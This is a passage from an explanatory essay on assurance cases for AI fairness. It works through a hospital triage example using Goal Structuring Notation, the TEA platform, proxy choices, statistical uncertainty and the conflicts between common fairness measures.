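Certification bodies need requirements they can apply to many systems, so *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) starts from the research literature and expert opinion rather than from one project. It sets out six overall requirements, such as human oversight and the inclusion of affected people, then more specific ones under six principles.

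A team using the catalogue first rates its system's risk under each principle, in line with the categories of the EU's AI Act. For fairness, the risk is high if the system processes sensitive characteristics, or variables that stand in for them, in a critical service. The triage tool would be high risk if it used patients' age or sex. If a system's use could violate fundamental rights, the only requirement is to terminate it. In all other cases, the team analyses the system for bias, discloses the findings, reduces biased outcomes and, especially where the risk is high, arranges for people to review the system's decisions. This process produces a risk rating, a bias analysis, published documentation and corrective measures.

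A catalogue makes systems easier to compare, as the developer in the mental health workshop wanted, but it does so by leaving the hardest terms undefined. In Corrêa and Mönig's example, a credit system gives good scores to 85% of a majority group and 50% of a minority, which they say might indicate a fairness violation. They set no general limit on the gap, and they accept that minimum requirements always depend on context. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) similarly warns that no list of principles can account for everything. The catalogue would require the triage team to look for bias and disclose the result, but the team would still have to decide whether to compare patients by age, by neighbourhood or by both, and how large a gap is too large.

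| Method | Starting point | Output | Who shapes the wording | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Participants' values and concerns | Goals, draft claims and reusable templates | Whoever takes part, and the organisers | Definitions on which participants disagree |
| E-LENS | Users' requirements and possible losses | Requirements linked to hazards, with ways to verify them, and a report | Suppliers, users, validators and regulators | The concerns of people who are not users |
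| General catalogue | Research literature and expert opinion | A risk rating and a list of required actions | The catalogue's authors, then each team | Definitions and thresholds for the particular system |

The triage team could combine them. It could use the catalogue to check that it hasn't left out a whole subject, ask patients and staff which losses they could not accept, and then use hazard analysis to turn those losses into requirements.

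### When the measure replaces the concept

Even a precise claim can be about the wrong thing. Burr and Leslie give the example of a children's social care model that predicts which children are "at risk". Developers can't read that directly from a database, so they need a proxy, or measurable stand-in. One candidate is whether a child enters care within six months of a visit from child protective services. Burr and Leslie ask whether this proxy is reasonable but do not answer.

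There are good reasons to doubt that entry into care shows whether a child was in danger. A child may be in danger without entering care, because the social worker missed the signs, no foster home was free or the harm came in the seventh month. Another child may have been in danger until the visit brought effective help, and the record will show that child as never at risk. An authority also decides who enters care, so entry reflects its budget and habits as well as the child's situation.

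Suppose 100 children are in danger in each of two districts. Officials take 80 of them into care in one district and 40 in the other, and no other children enter care. A model that predicts entry into care perfectly will flag exactly those children. Measured against the records, it makes no errors in either district, so it would meet any limit on the difference in error rates. But it misses 20 endangered children in one district and 60 in the other. More testing against the same records would only make the team more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the model works equally well in both.

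The example claim about the triage tool has the same weakness. It counts only patients who became critically ill, so it leaves out those whom prompt treatment protected. Suppose 100 patients would become critically ill without prompt care. Staff prioritize 90 of them, and treatment prevents critical illness in 50 of those. That leaves 50 critically ill patients, 10 of them from the ordinary queue. The recorded rate of missed deterioration is 20%, although staff missed only 10% of the patients in danger. If treatment works better for one group than for another, the gap between their recorded rates will be misleading too.

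Corrêa and Mönig also use the word "proxy", but they mean an input that stands in for a sensitive characteristic, as an address can for race in a segregated city. A team that looks for proxies only among the inputs can overlook a bad proxy in the outcome the model predicts.

People with direct experience can often spot a bad proxy. In the mental health workshops, users pointed out that someone who stops using an app may be deeply depressed, or may be busy with good things elsewhere. A developer who treats time in the app as a sign of well-being would record low well-being in both cases.

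One remedy is to make a separate property claim about the proxy. The social care team could ask experienced social workers to review a sample of case files without knowing which children entered care, then compare their judgements with the records in each district. The reviewers can also be wrong, and the files may be incomplete, but a large mismatch in one district would still be a good reason not to use the proxy there. The team also has to write down the warrant, which is the assurance specialists' term for the reason why evidence about the proxy supports a claim about the concept.

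### Who may settle the definition

Some disagreements about a definition are about facts. For example, people who know the records and the families can investigate whether entry into care matches real danger. Whether it is worse to miss a child in danger than to intrude on a family unnecessarily is a question of values, and expertise in statistics gives nobody special authority to answer it.

Burr and Leslie would give affected people a large part in such decisions. In their example, the team defends its choice of fairness measure by saying that a representative group of stakeholders and experts selected it through deliberation. This is a good reason to think the choice is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the measure works. Burr and Leslie also say that deliberation should build consensus without assuming that any exists beforehand, but they give no rule for what to do if the group can't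 agree.

The Alan Turing Institute suggests that people may widely agree on which mental health outcomes are bad, such as suicide and chronic stress, but that good outcomes vary and recovery means different things to different people. A system designed around one idea of recovery may benefit only the users who share it. A team could therefore first set firm limits on the harms, then let users choose among several positive goals.

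Regulators can settle some of the rest. The UK's Office for AI called on them to interpret fairness for their own sectors and decide where it is relevant. A shared definition would stop each supplier from choosing one that its product already meets, and a public regulator has a better claim to make that choice than a private company. But a national regulator is unlikely to know which groups a particular emergency department serves badly. It is better placed to set minimum standards, rule out unacceptable definitions, and let hospitals and their patients add local detail.

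Where disagreement remains, the organisation that uses the system has to choose a definition, since it can't run the triage tool on two thresholds at once. It should choose before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever definition the tool meets. It should also publish the objections of those it overruled. Burr and Leslie want every assurance case to stay open to challenge, including its goal. If the hospital later accepts an objection and changes its definition, it should report the old results under both versions, so that patients can see whether the tool improved or only the wording changed.

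## Linking claims to evidence in an assurance case

Once the triage team has a precise claim, it can build an assurance case that connects the claim to evidence. Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s.

### Goal Structuring Notation

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) defines six main elements. The examples below are adapted from it.

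| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the smaller claims support the larger one | Argue by dealing with each identified hazard |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | The design documents for the press |
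| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose | The team has identified all credible hazards |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | A safety standard permits this approach |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | An inspection report |

Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The support arrows can't form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. An assumption attached to a claim applies to everything below it, so one bad assumption near the top can undermine a whole branch.

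Tim Kelly, an engineer at York, set out six steps for building a case in his 1998 doctoral thesis. The working group illustrates them with a fictional factory press. First, the author states the top claim, that the press is acceptably safe to operate in the plant. Second, the author gives the context, in this example the design of the press, its operation and the plant. Third, the author chooses a strategy. The case for the press uses two, dealing with every identified hazard and showing compliance with the relevant safety standards. Fourth, the author gives the basis for each strategy, such as the list of hazards, and any assumptions behind it.

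In the fifth step, the author carries out the strategy by writing a smaller claim for each item on the list. One such claim is that the team has sufficiently reduced the risk of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands. The author then repeats the process for each smaller claim until it is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. In the sixth step, the author cites that evidence. For the drive machinery, the most specific claim is that a safety cage surrounds the moving parts, and the evidence is an inspection report.

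Authors often skip the middle of this chain. If the diagram goes straight from "the press is safe" to "there is a cage", a reader can't tell which danger the cage removes or whether others remain. Authors may also find that they have no evidence for a claim at the bottom of the chain. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises looking for more evidence and, if there is none, weakening the claim and revising every claim above that depends on it. If the hospital's records contain too few critically ill patients under 30 to test the triage tool on them, the team would have to change "adult patients" to "patients over 30" in every claim up to and including the goal.

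A team that has already run its tests can instead start from the evidence and work up to the claims. This can help a project that has many reports but no argument, though the team may end up claiming whatever it happened to measure.

The working group's advice on defining terms transfers badly to ethics. It lets authors leave "safe" undefined in the top claim because the argument below will show what the word means. That may work for a press, where hazard lists and safety standards limit what an author can leave out. But a supplier could define "fair" by whatever tests its product had already passed. Burr and Leslie attach a definition to the goal claim, which is safer.

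### A simpler notation for a wider group

Burr and Leslie keep the basic structure of GSN but use fewer kinds of element. Evidence supports property claims, which support a goal claim, and a warrant explains each connection. They chose simplicity over completeness so that people without engineering training could take part. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case*, a guide to a later version of the method, describes its cases as less expressive than those in GSN but hopefully easier to understand.

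In May 2024, the guide had an element for context but none for assumptions or justifications, so a team that assumed next year's patients would resemble last year's had no set place to say so. The guide was also looser than GSN about strategies. In GSN, a strategy describes only the argument, because a claim placed in a strategy tends to go without evidence. The guide's examples of strategies included "Use interpretable models", which describes something the team does to the system. A reader may not notice that nobody has shown the models to be interpretable.

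The TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide*, which accompanies free software for building these cases, has since fixed some of these problems. It lets authors attach context, assumptions and justifications to any claim or strategy, and its sample strategies now describe arguments, such as one that goes through the stages of a project in turn. But it still has no separate element for a warrant, and authors can't attach a justification to a piece of evidence. They have to put the warrant in the justification of the claim above, where it is easy to leave out. The guide also has no equivalent of GSN's extensions for recording counter-arguments and for arguing separately about how much confidence a link deserves.

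The simpler notation is still the better choice for a workshop with patients and nurses, because patients can only object to a diagram if they can read it, and an engineer can add detail later.

### One branch of the triage case

The outline below develops one branch of the triage case. All its details and figures are illustrative.

- Goal claim: When emergency staff use the tool to sort adult patients, the gap in missed deterioration between the most and the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods falls from five percentage points in the year before to two or less in the first year of use, and the rate rises in neither group.
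  - Context: The claim covers one hospital. Staff have "missed" a patient if they sent the patient to the ordinary queue and the patient became critically ill within 24 hours.
  - Strategy: Argue over the stages of the project.
    - Property claim 1 (design): A panel of clinicians and social care workers checked the records for diagnostic access bias, and no serious problem remained unresolved when development began.
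    - Property claim 2 (development): Among patients who became critically ill, the shares whom the tool scores as low risk differ by no more than two percentage points between the two groups.
      - Evidence claim: In records that the team kept out of training, the tool gave a low-risk score to 16 of 400 such patients from the most deprived areas and 16 of 400 from the least deprived, which is 4% of each group.
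      - Evidence: Section 3 of the test report, with the dates of the records.
      - Warrant: A low-risk score can lead staff to send a patient in danger to the ordinary queue, which is the harm in the goal claim. Local patients and clinicians chose this comparison before the team ran the test.
      - Assumption: Next year's patients will resemble those in the records.
    - Property claim 3 (use): Staff can see the main reasons for every score and can override it without a manager's approval.

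Claims 1 and 3 still need evidence and warrants of their own. In GSN, the author would mark them with a small hollow diamond to show that they are unfinished.

The evidence claim is separate from the evidence because a test report may contain dozens of results, and the reader needs to know which one matters. A single document can also support several claims, as in Burr and Leslie's example of an equality impact assessment that supports two claims about a project. Reusing the assessment saves work, but if it is poor, both claims lose their support.

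### Why a good result needs a warrant

The idea of a warrant comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work on argument also shaped GSN. In Burr and Leslie's illustration, you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is very likely at the door. The warrant is that you expect your friend at this time. Without it, the knock could be anyone's. The conclusion includes the words "very likely" because the warrant makes it probable, not certain.

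Claims about fairness often lack this middle step. A team may claim that its model is fair because it trained the model to satisfy a fairness measure, and report excellent results on that measure. Burr and Leslie point out that the reader still doesn't know whether the measure was reliable or appropriate.

Suppose the triage team had compared how often the tool recommends the priority queue, and found that it does so for exactly 200 of every 1,000 patients from poorer areas and 200 of every 1,000 from richer areas. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients from poorer areas are in danger, but only 50 of the 1,000 from richer areas. The tool could recommend the priority queue for 70 of those 100 endangered patients and 45 of those 50, missing 30% of the endangered patients from poorer areas and 10% of those from richer areas. The team ran the test correctly and the rates match exactly, but the result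 isn't evidence of fairness until someone explains why fairness requires equal rates here. There might be a good explanation for invitations to a health check that everyone needs equally, but it is hard to think of one for an emergency department, where need differs.

The warrant in the outline has two parts because a legitimately chosen measure can still be a bad one. The first part connects the measure to the harm, and the second records who chose the measure.

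Burr and Leslie accept that a team may choose its claims and evidence before writing the full argument. They see a risk that the team will invent reasons afterwards, but they also note that writing the argument down may reveal a faulty assumption in it. Before seeing a test's results, the team can reduce this risk by recording why it chose the test.

Even the warrant in the outline can fail, because the test, like the goal claim, leaves out patients whom prompt treatment protected. A critic could therefore accept every figure in the test report and still reject the conclusion.

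### Judging one piece of evidence

Burr and Leslie borrow three tests from the law. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim. The tool's overall accuracy is barely relevant to property claim 2, because a tool can be accurate overall but much less accurate for one group. Evidence is material if it could affect the outcome. A long report showing that people in poor areas have worse health is relevant to the triage case, but it is immaterial if everyone already accepts this. Evidence is admissible if no other rule excludes it. A court may refuse hearsay even when it is relevant and material, and a reviewer might refuse a supplier's accuracy figure if nobody outside the company can examine the data behind it.

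Admissibility is the hardest of the three to apply, because assurance cases mostly lack the settled rules of evidence that courts have. Burr and Leslie offer no general rule, but say that whether something counts as evidence depends partly on whether its recipient finds that it supports a reasonable inference, and that a reviewer who trusts the team may accept a statement without a document. That is realistic, but it is risky if the only recipient is a colleague, because the patients may have no reason to share the colleague's trust. The hospital should therefore apply the standard of its most sceptical reasonable reader. Where that reader can't see the evidence, as with patient records, Burr and Leslie suggest preparing versions with different levels of detail and letting independent auditors examine the sensitive parts.

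The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds more specific questions for reviewers, and two of them expose weaknesses in the triage branch. One is how easily a small change in the evidence would undermine the claim. The tool missed 4% of each group, but with only 400 patients in each, the real gap could plausibly be as large as about 2.7 percentage points, and the claim allows only two. With 1,600 patients in each group, that margin would shrink to about 1.4 points, so the team needs more records before it can rely on the result.

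The pieces of evidence may also not be independent, because the panel and the test both used the hospital's records. If those records leave out people who seldom see a doctor, the panel may not notice, and the test will leave them out too. Two favourable reports would then provide little more evidence than one.

### When every item is sound and the case still fails

Burr and Leslie want reviewers to judge the evidence at three levels: each item, all the items supporting a claim, and the whole case in relation to the goal. The evidence can be strong at the first two levels and still fail at the third.

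Suppose the triage team enlarges its test and the tool still misses 4% of endangered patients in each group. The panel has worked carefully on the data. Observers on the day shift confirm that staff understand the scores and override them when they should. Each property claim now has sound evidence and a reasonable warrant.

But agency nurses cover the night shift, and they have no login for the tool. Without it, they miss 12% of endangered patients from both kinds of area. People from poorer areas also arrive at night more often, perhaps because they can't leave work during the day. Of 400 endangered patients from the poorest areas, 100 come by day and 300 by night, while for the richest areas the numbers are reversed. The hospital misses 40 patients from the poorest areas (4 by day and 36 by night), or 10%, and 24 from the richest (12 by day and 12 by night), or 6%. The gap is four points,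 so the goal claim is false.

The team's evidence was all correct, but they had no claim that staff use the tool on every shift, and checking the existing evidence more closely would not have supplied one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls this a problem of coverage. It also warns that a good case can't be selective, and that noticing missing facts takes extensive knowledge of the field. Here, a night nurse is more likely to have that knowledge than a statistician, which is a reason to keep the notation simple enough for nurses to read.

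### Reflecting, acting and justifying

The team would have been more likely to notice the night shift if it had started the case early. Burr and Leslie describe the work as a cycle that runs through every stage of a project. A team reflects on its goal and on what would have to be true for the system to meet it, acts to make those things true, and justifies its claims with evidence of what it did.

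Kelly had already proposed that a safety case should grow in three versions. The preliminary version outlines the argument and the evidence the team expects to collect, the interim version reflects what the team has learned from designing the system, and the operational version adds evidence from testing and use. In a preliminary triage case, property claim 2 would have a blank for the test result, and a nurse reading the draft could ask about night shifts while there was still time to arrange the logins. Burr and Leslie make this process a cycle, because use brings new information and people's ethical expectations change. If monitoring reveals that agency nurses lack access at night, the team has to reflect again and either give them access or narrow the claim to day shifts.

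One of Burr and Leslie's examples shows how the cycle can become too easy. A team adopts the goal of sustainability, carries out an impact assessment during planning, and uses the assessment as evidence that it has met the goal for that phase. The assessment shows that the team looked for harms, but the claim that it avoided any needs separate evidence about what the team changed afterwards. Burr and Leslie see a similar danger in automated reporting, which could produce too many documents while developers lose touch with the project.

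### Argument patterns

Teams that build similar systems can reuse an argument pattern, which is a template with gaps for the details of each project. Ward and Habli published one in 2020 for the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Each team specifies the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. A GSN pattern can also leave part of the argument's structure open, for instance by requiring at least two of five possible lines of argument.

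Burr and Leslie think ethical patterns will have more legitimacy if they arise from practice. If several teams working on human dignity in criminal justice separately arrived at the same structure, that would be a reason to trust it. They would also accept patterns that stakeholders develop through deliberation. The TEA Platform's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* reports deliberative work in which about 45 researchers and developers helped draft three patterns for digital twins (virtual models that receive data from the things they represent), covering health, infrastructure and the natural environment. These participants were a narrower group than Burr and Leslie had in mind.

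Porter and colleagues combine the two approaches in their PRAISE pattern, which covers several ethical principles in one argument. They fix the structure in advance and want affected people to help fill it in for each system. They also warn against applying it mechanically.

Teams may be tempted to reuse a pattern mechanically because its wording already sounds convincing. Suppose a second hospital copies the triage branch and changes only the name and the figures. It may keep the sentence saying that local patients and clinicians chose the comparison, although nobody there has asked them. It may also keep the strategy and so repeat the omission of a claim about night shifts. Burr and Leslie add that patterns usually suit the field they came from, so one for the security of financial software would need drastic changes before it could support a claim about the safety of a medical device.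 A good precaution is for the new team to check again whether each warrant and assumption in the pattern holds.

### The TEA platform in 2026

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have built software for this work, the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform. The platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes three parts: an interactive tool for drawing cases, training materials, and a public area for sharing cases and patterns. Team members can comment on individual elements and control who may view or edit a case. An organisation with sensitive information can run the software on its own computers.

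The TEA Platform's training materials include a fictional company whose recruitment system handles more than 10,000 job applications a month. Learners consider whether the company's claims are convincing and whether its evidence supports them. This is useful practice because the software can't make those judgements. It blocks links of the wrong type, such as one between a goal claim and a piece of evidence, but it can't check whether a permitted link makes sense. The sample evidence in the platform's guide includes a fairness audit showing "demographic parity within 2%", which means nearly equal rates of favourable decisions between groups. An author could attach this audit to the triage case without explaining why equal rates matter there, which would repeat the mistake of counting priority places.

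In early 2026 the platform was usable but unfinished. In January its developers listed plugin support as "coming soon", and the TEA Platform's *Changelog* gave no release date for version 0.2.0 and mentioned a plan to modernise the infrastructure. A research programme on digital twins of the heart and circulation has funded the project since October 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *assuranceplatform*, an automatically compiled record of the code, showed steady work by a small group, with 58 proposed code changes from five contributors in a year and 41 open issues.

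There is little evidence that organisations rely on the platform. The OECD's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, listed no use cases at the end of 2025. Some organisations may use the software privately, but that does little to advance the plan to develop standards of evidence from a shared library, because the plan depends on people publishing their cases.

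### Is it too much work for a small organisation?

A full case for the triage tool would take workshops, a panel, a large test, observation on every shift and regular revision. A big hospital might manage that, but a clinic with one data analyst could not. The Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a case study for the UK government, adds that the time and capacity needed can also be a barrier in large or distributed teams.

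The benefits of safety cases are also hard to prove. Burr and Leslie cite Sujan and Habli (2021), who give two reasons for the lack of conclusive evidence. The accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare, so there are few data, and industries build their cases so differently that researchers can't easily tell which features help. A large budget doesn't guarantee a good case either. BAE Systems, a major defence company, produced the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. An official review found that the work had become a paperwork exercise and had missed the key dangers.

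Burr and Leslie accept the concern about small organisations as valid and answer it with a principle of proportionality. A very low-risk project may not need an extensive case, and its team can use the method to guide its thinking and record the result. For other projects, they say, much of the evidence will already exist, because teams have to produce data protection assessments and test reports anyway. Patterns, better-trained regulators and certificates that reviewers already trust should reduce the work further.

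The reply is convincing for small organisations with low-risk systems. A clinic that uses a simple score to decide who gets a flu vaccination reminder could fit one goal claim and two or three property claims on a single page. It should still include the warrants, because each takes only a sentence or two and without them the page is just a list of documents.

The argument from proportionality is much less convincing for a small company that sells a triage tool. Proportionality depends on the risk to patients, and a patient whom the tool misses is in the same danger whether the supplier has five employees or 5,000. The company therefore needs a full assurance case, which it may not be able to afford. The clinic that buys the tool may also lack the information to build the case itself. Burr and Leslie suggest dividing a large case into modules and making each organisation legally accountable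 for its own, though they describe modular cases as an open research question even in safety engineering. The supplier could write the module on the model once for all its customers, and each clinic would add claims about its own patients and shifts. If the supplier can't produce its module, the clinic has a good reason not to buy the tool.

Scaling the assurance case to the level of risk also gives organisations an incentive to rate their own risks as low, so a regulator or professional body could publish examples of systems that need only the one-page version.

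## Showing that a system is fair

Most fairness cases include at least one comparison between groups, and the result depends heavily on which comparison the team chooses. Suppose the triage team tests a new version of its tool on past patients from two groups. (The figures are invented.) Group A has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 deteriorated. The tool flags 160 of those 200 for the priority queue, and 80 of the 800 who did not deteriorate. Group B has 500 patients, of whom 50 deteriorated. The tool flags 33 of those 50, and 45 of the other 450.

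Four measures are common. In the formulas below, P is a probability, F means that the tool flags a patient, and D means that the patient deteriorates.

| Measure | Formula | In words | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(F given A) = P(F given B) | The tool flags the same share of each group | 24% | 16% |
| Equal opportunity | P(F given D and A) = P(F given D and B) | Among patients who deteriorate, the tool flags the same share of each group | 80% | 66% |
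| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and P(F given not D and A) = P(F given not D and B) | The tool also flags the same share of the patients who stay well | 80% and 10% | 66% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | P(D given F and A) = P(D given F and B) | Among flagged patients, the same share of each group deteriorates | 67% | 42% |

The tool's detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of deteriorating patients it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of well patients it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The tool has equal false positive rates but fails all four measures.

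### What each measure is for

Demographic parity addresses the worry that one group gets less of something good, or more of something bad, regardless of what is recorded about its members. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions. It is poorly suited to an emergency department, as the earlier example of equal priority rates showed.

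*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two further objections to demographic parity. A tool can satisfy it by choosing the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, which can happen by accident if the tool has few training records from the second group. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect tool, because in this example such a tool would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

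Demographic parity is a more plausible requirement when injustice has shaped the data. However, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) conclude in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that knowing whether the differences between groups are just does not settle whether to require it. They give two counterexamples to the rule that parity should be required exactly when unjust social conditions or measurement errors have caused those differences.

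Equal opportunity is the idea that people with the same claim to help should have the same chance of getting it. Hardt and colleagues illustrate it with loans, where everyone who would repay should have an equal chance of borrowing. Equalised odds also covers people whom the system flags wrongly. Wrong flags are serious when they can keep a defendant in jail, but less so in triage, where a false alarm mostly means that a well patient sees a doctor early, though other patients may then wait longer.

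Predictive parity means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group. A nurse who learns that most flags in group B are false alarms may begin to ignore them, including the correct ones. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to decision-makers, and equal error rates more to the people their decisions affect.

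### What a small sample can support

Suppose the team wants to claim that the two groups' detection rates differ by at most 0.05. The observed gap is 0.14, but another sample of patients would have given a different figure. The standard error of the gap is the square root of (0.80 × 0.20 / 200) + (0.66 × 0.34 / 50), or about 0.073. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.14, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.28.

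These data can neither support nor refute the claim, because the interval lies mostly above 0.05 but partly below it. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 deteriorating patients in group B, so testing the tool on more patients from group A would hardly reduce it.

To estimate the gap to within 0.05, the team would need roughly 590 deteriorating patients in each group (1.96² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.05²). Only one patient in ten deteriorates in group B, so the team would have to test about 5,900 patients from that group, nearly 12 times as many as it has. Even that might not be enough to support the claim, since the whole interval has to lie below 0.05. If the detection rates turned out to be 0.80 and 0.78, the team would need about 1,400 deteriorating patients in each group.

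Many fairness checks skip this calculation and compare a single figure with a fixed threshold. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) point out that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They propose a test that uses a standard interval like the one above when every relevant count is at least 30, and a Bayesian method otherwise. The Bayesian method starts from a weak assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

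The test was developed for demographic parity, but the same approach works for detection rates. The tool missed only 17 deteriorating patients in group B, so the team would use the Bayesian method, which gives an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.29. This interval barely excludes zero and the standard one barely includes it, so a team that asked only whether the gap was statistically significant could get either answer, depending on its method. But both intervals include 0.05, so the team's claim remains unsettled.

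Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before their test can detect a disadvantage, even if every member is rejected. The problem gets worse when a team looks at people who belong to several groups at once, because fewer people belong to each combination.

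A test that finds no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness, because a team with few records could pass it easily. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing the raw gaps, the intervals, the size of each group and the smallest gap the test could have detected. It also recommends treating a group too small to test as unresolved. If someone suspects harm in such a group, the team should look at other evidence, including the features the system uses, the structure of the decision procedure and documented practice.

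The hospital still has to decide what to do while the question is open. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that considers the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds the limit, the width of the interval, the number of relevant patients, and the costs of acting and of waiting. The method then recommends correcting the system, monitoring it, collecting more data or doing nothing for now. In their simulations, it reduced the average cost of decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the observed gap alone. Fan and Wang present its recommendations as better supported by the data, not as morally correct.

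In the triage example, the probability that the true gap exceeds 0.05 is about 0.9, but group B has only 50 deteriorating patients. Fan and Wang's approach would probably lead the hospital to collect more data. But that could take years, and a missed patient may die. In the meantime, the hospital should also have a nurse recheck the unflagged patients in group B, since this costs little and is easy to stop if the gap proves to be noise.

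### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the team improves the tool until it detects 80% of deteriorating patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others in both groups. It now satisfies equalised odds. Let p be the share of a group who deteriorate. The tool correctly flags TPR·p of the group and wrongly flags FPR·(1 − p), so the share of flags that are right is:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

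For group A, where p is 0.20, this is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 0.67. For group B, where p is 0.10, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 0.47. The tool flags deteriorating patients at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for well patients, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in group B. This is because group B has more well patients for each deteriorating one, so the same false positive rate produces more false alarms for each correct flag. Demographic parity fails as well, because the tool flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B.

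Detecting every patient in group B would raise precision there only to 0.53, so the team can't close the gap in precision through better detection alone. To reach 0.67 with the detection rate still at 0.80, the team would have to cut the false positive rate in group B to about 4.4%. The tool would then satisfy equal opportunity and predictive parity, but no longer equalised odds. The tool would also need better information about group B, because only raising the score required for a flag would make it miss more patients.

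This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity.

Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended within two years. Her equation is a rearrangement of the one above:

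FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If a tool has the same precision in two groups but the base rate p differs, its false positive rate and detection rate can't both match across the groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* notes an exception for a tool that produces no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which requires, for example, that in each group about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 deteriorate. The second requires people who deteriorate to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who stay well. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups deteriorate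 at the same rate.

A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of people who deteriorate. Let p be the share of a group that deteriorates, x the average score of people who stay well, and y the average score of people who deteriorate. Then (1 − p)·x + p·y = p, so x = (1 − y)·p/(1 − p). With the rates in the triage example, x would have to be a quarter of 1 − y in group A and a ninth of 1 − y in group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, both can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score is always right.

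Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of those two special cases nearly holds. The result applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the tool with a panel of doctors would not avoid the conflict.

A reviewer therefore can't reasonably demand that a fairness case satisfy every measure. But the theorems prove only that some imbalance must exist, so the team still has to show that the imbalance in its own system is no larger than necessary and falls where it does least harm.

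### Choosing a measure

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, propose exposing the moral assumptions in each measure by asking how much a decision benefits or harms people, which groups to compare, who has a claim to the benefit, and what makes its distribution just. For loans, equal opportunity assumes that a loan is worth the same to every borrower and that only people who would repay have a claim to one. It also assumes that justice means equality, even if achieving it leaves both groups worse off, a problem philosophers call the levelling-down objection.

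Their medical example shows how a measure can harm the group it should protect. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects, which are more common in a minority group. A patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life for each year with the untreated cancer and 0.8 for each year with the side effects, so the drug is worth taking only for patients with at least an even chance of avoiding the side effects. If a hospital already treats everyone above that level, demographic parity would require it to treat more minority patients whom the drug will probably harm. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding the side effects would lose 0.56 healthy years on average with treatment and 0.4 without it.

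*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann, 2022) turns this kind of analysis into a procedure that starts with a moral assessment of the situation, uses the answers to choose a fairness measure, and then looks for the best decisions that satisfy it. The order matters because a team that starts with the measures available in its software may never examine the assumptions behind them.

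Equal opportunity is the best main measure for triage because the worst harm is leaving a patient who is in danger in the ordinary queue, and nearly everyone in danger benefits from a flag. The detection gap is also easier to explain as a difference in waiting time, which can be calculated using the approach in Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference in sentence between two groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in how often they get the label. Similarly, if flagged patients wait 10 minutes and others wait 70, a detection gap of 0.14 means that deteriorating patients in group B wait 8.4 minutes longer on average. The team should still publish the false positive rates and precision so that patients and nurses can see the drawbacks of this choice.

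### Two ways to argue for fairness

A measure still has to be part of an argument that the system is fair. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) organises its argument by the stages of a project. Its example is a tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, so that clinicians can decide whom to treat.

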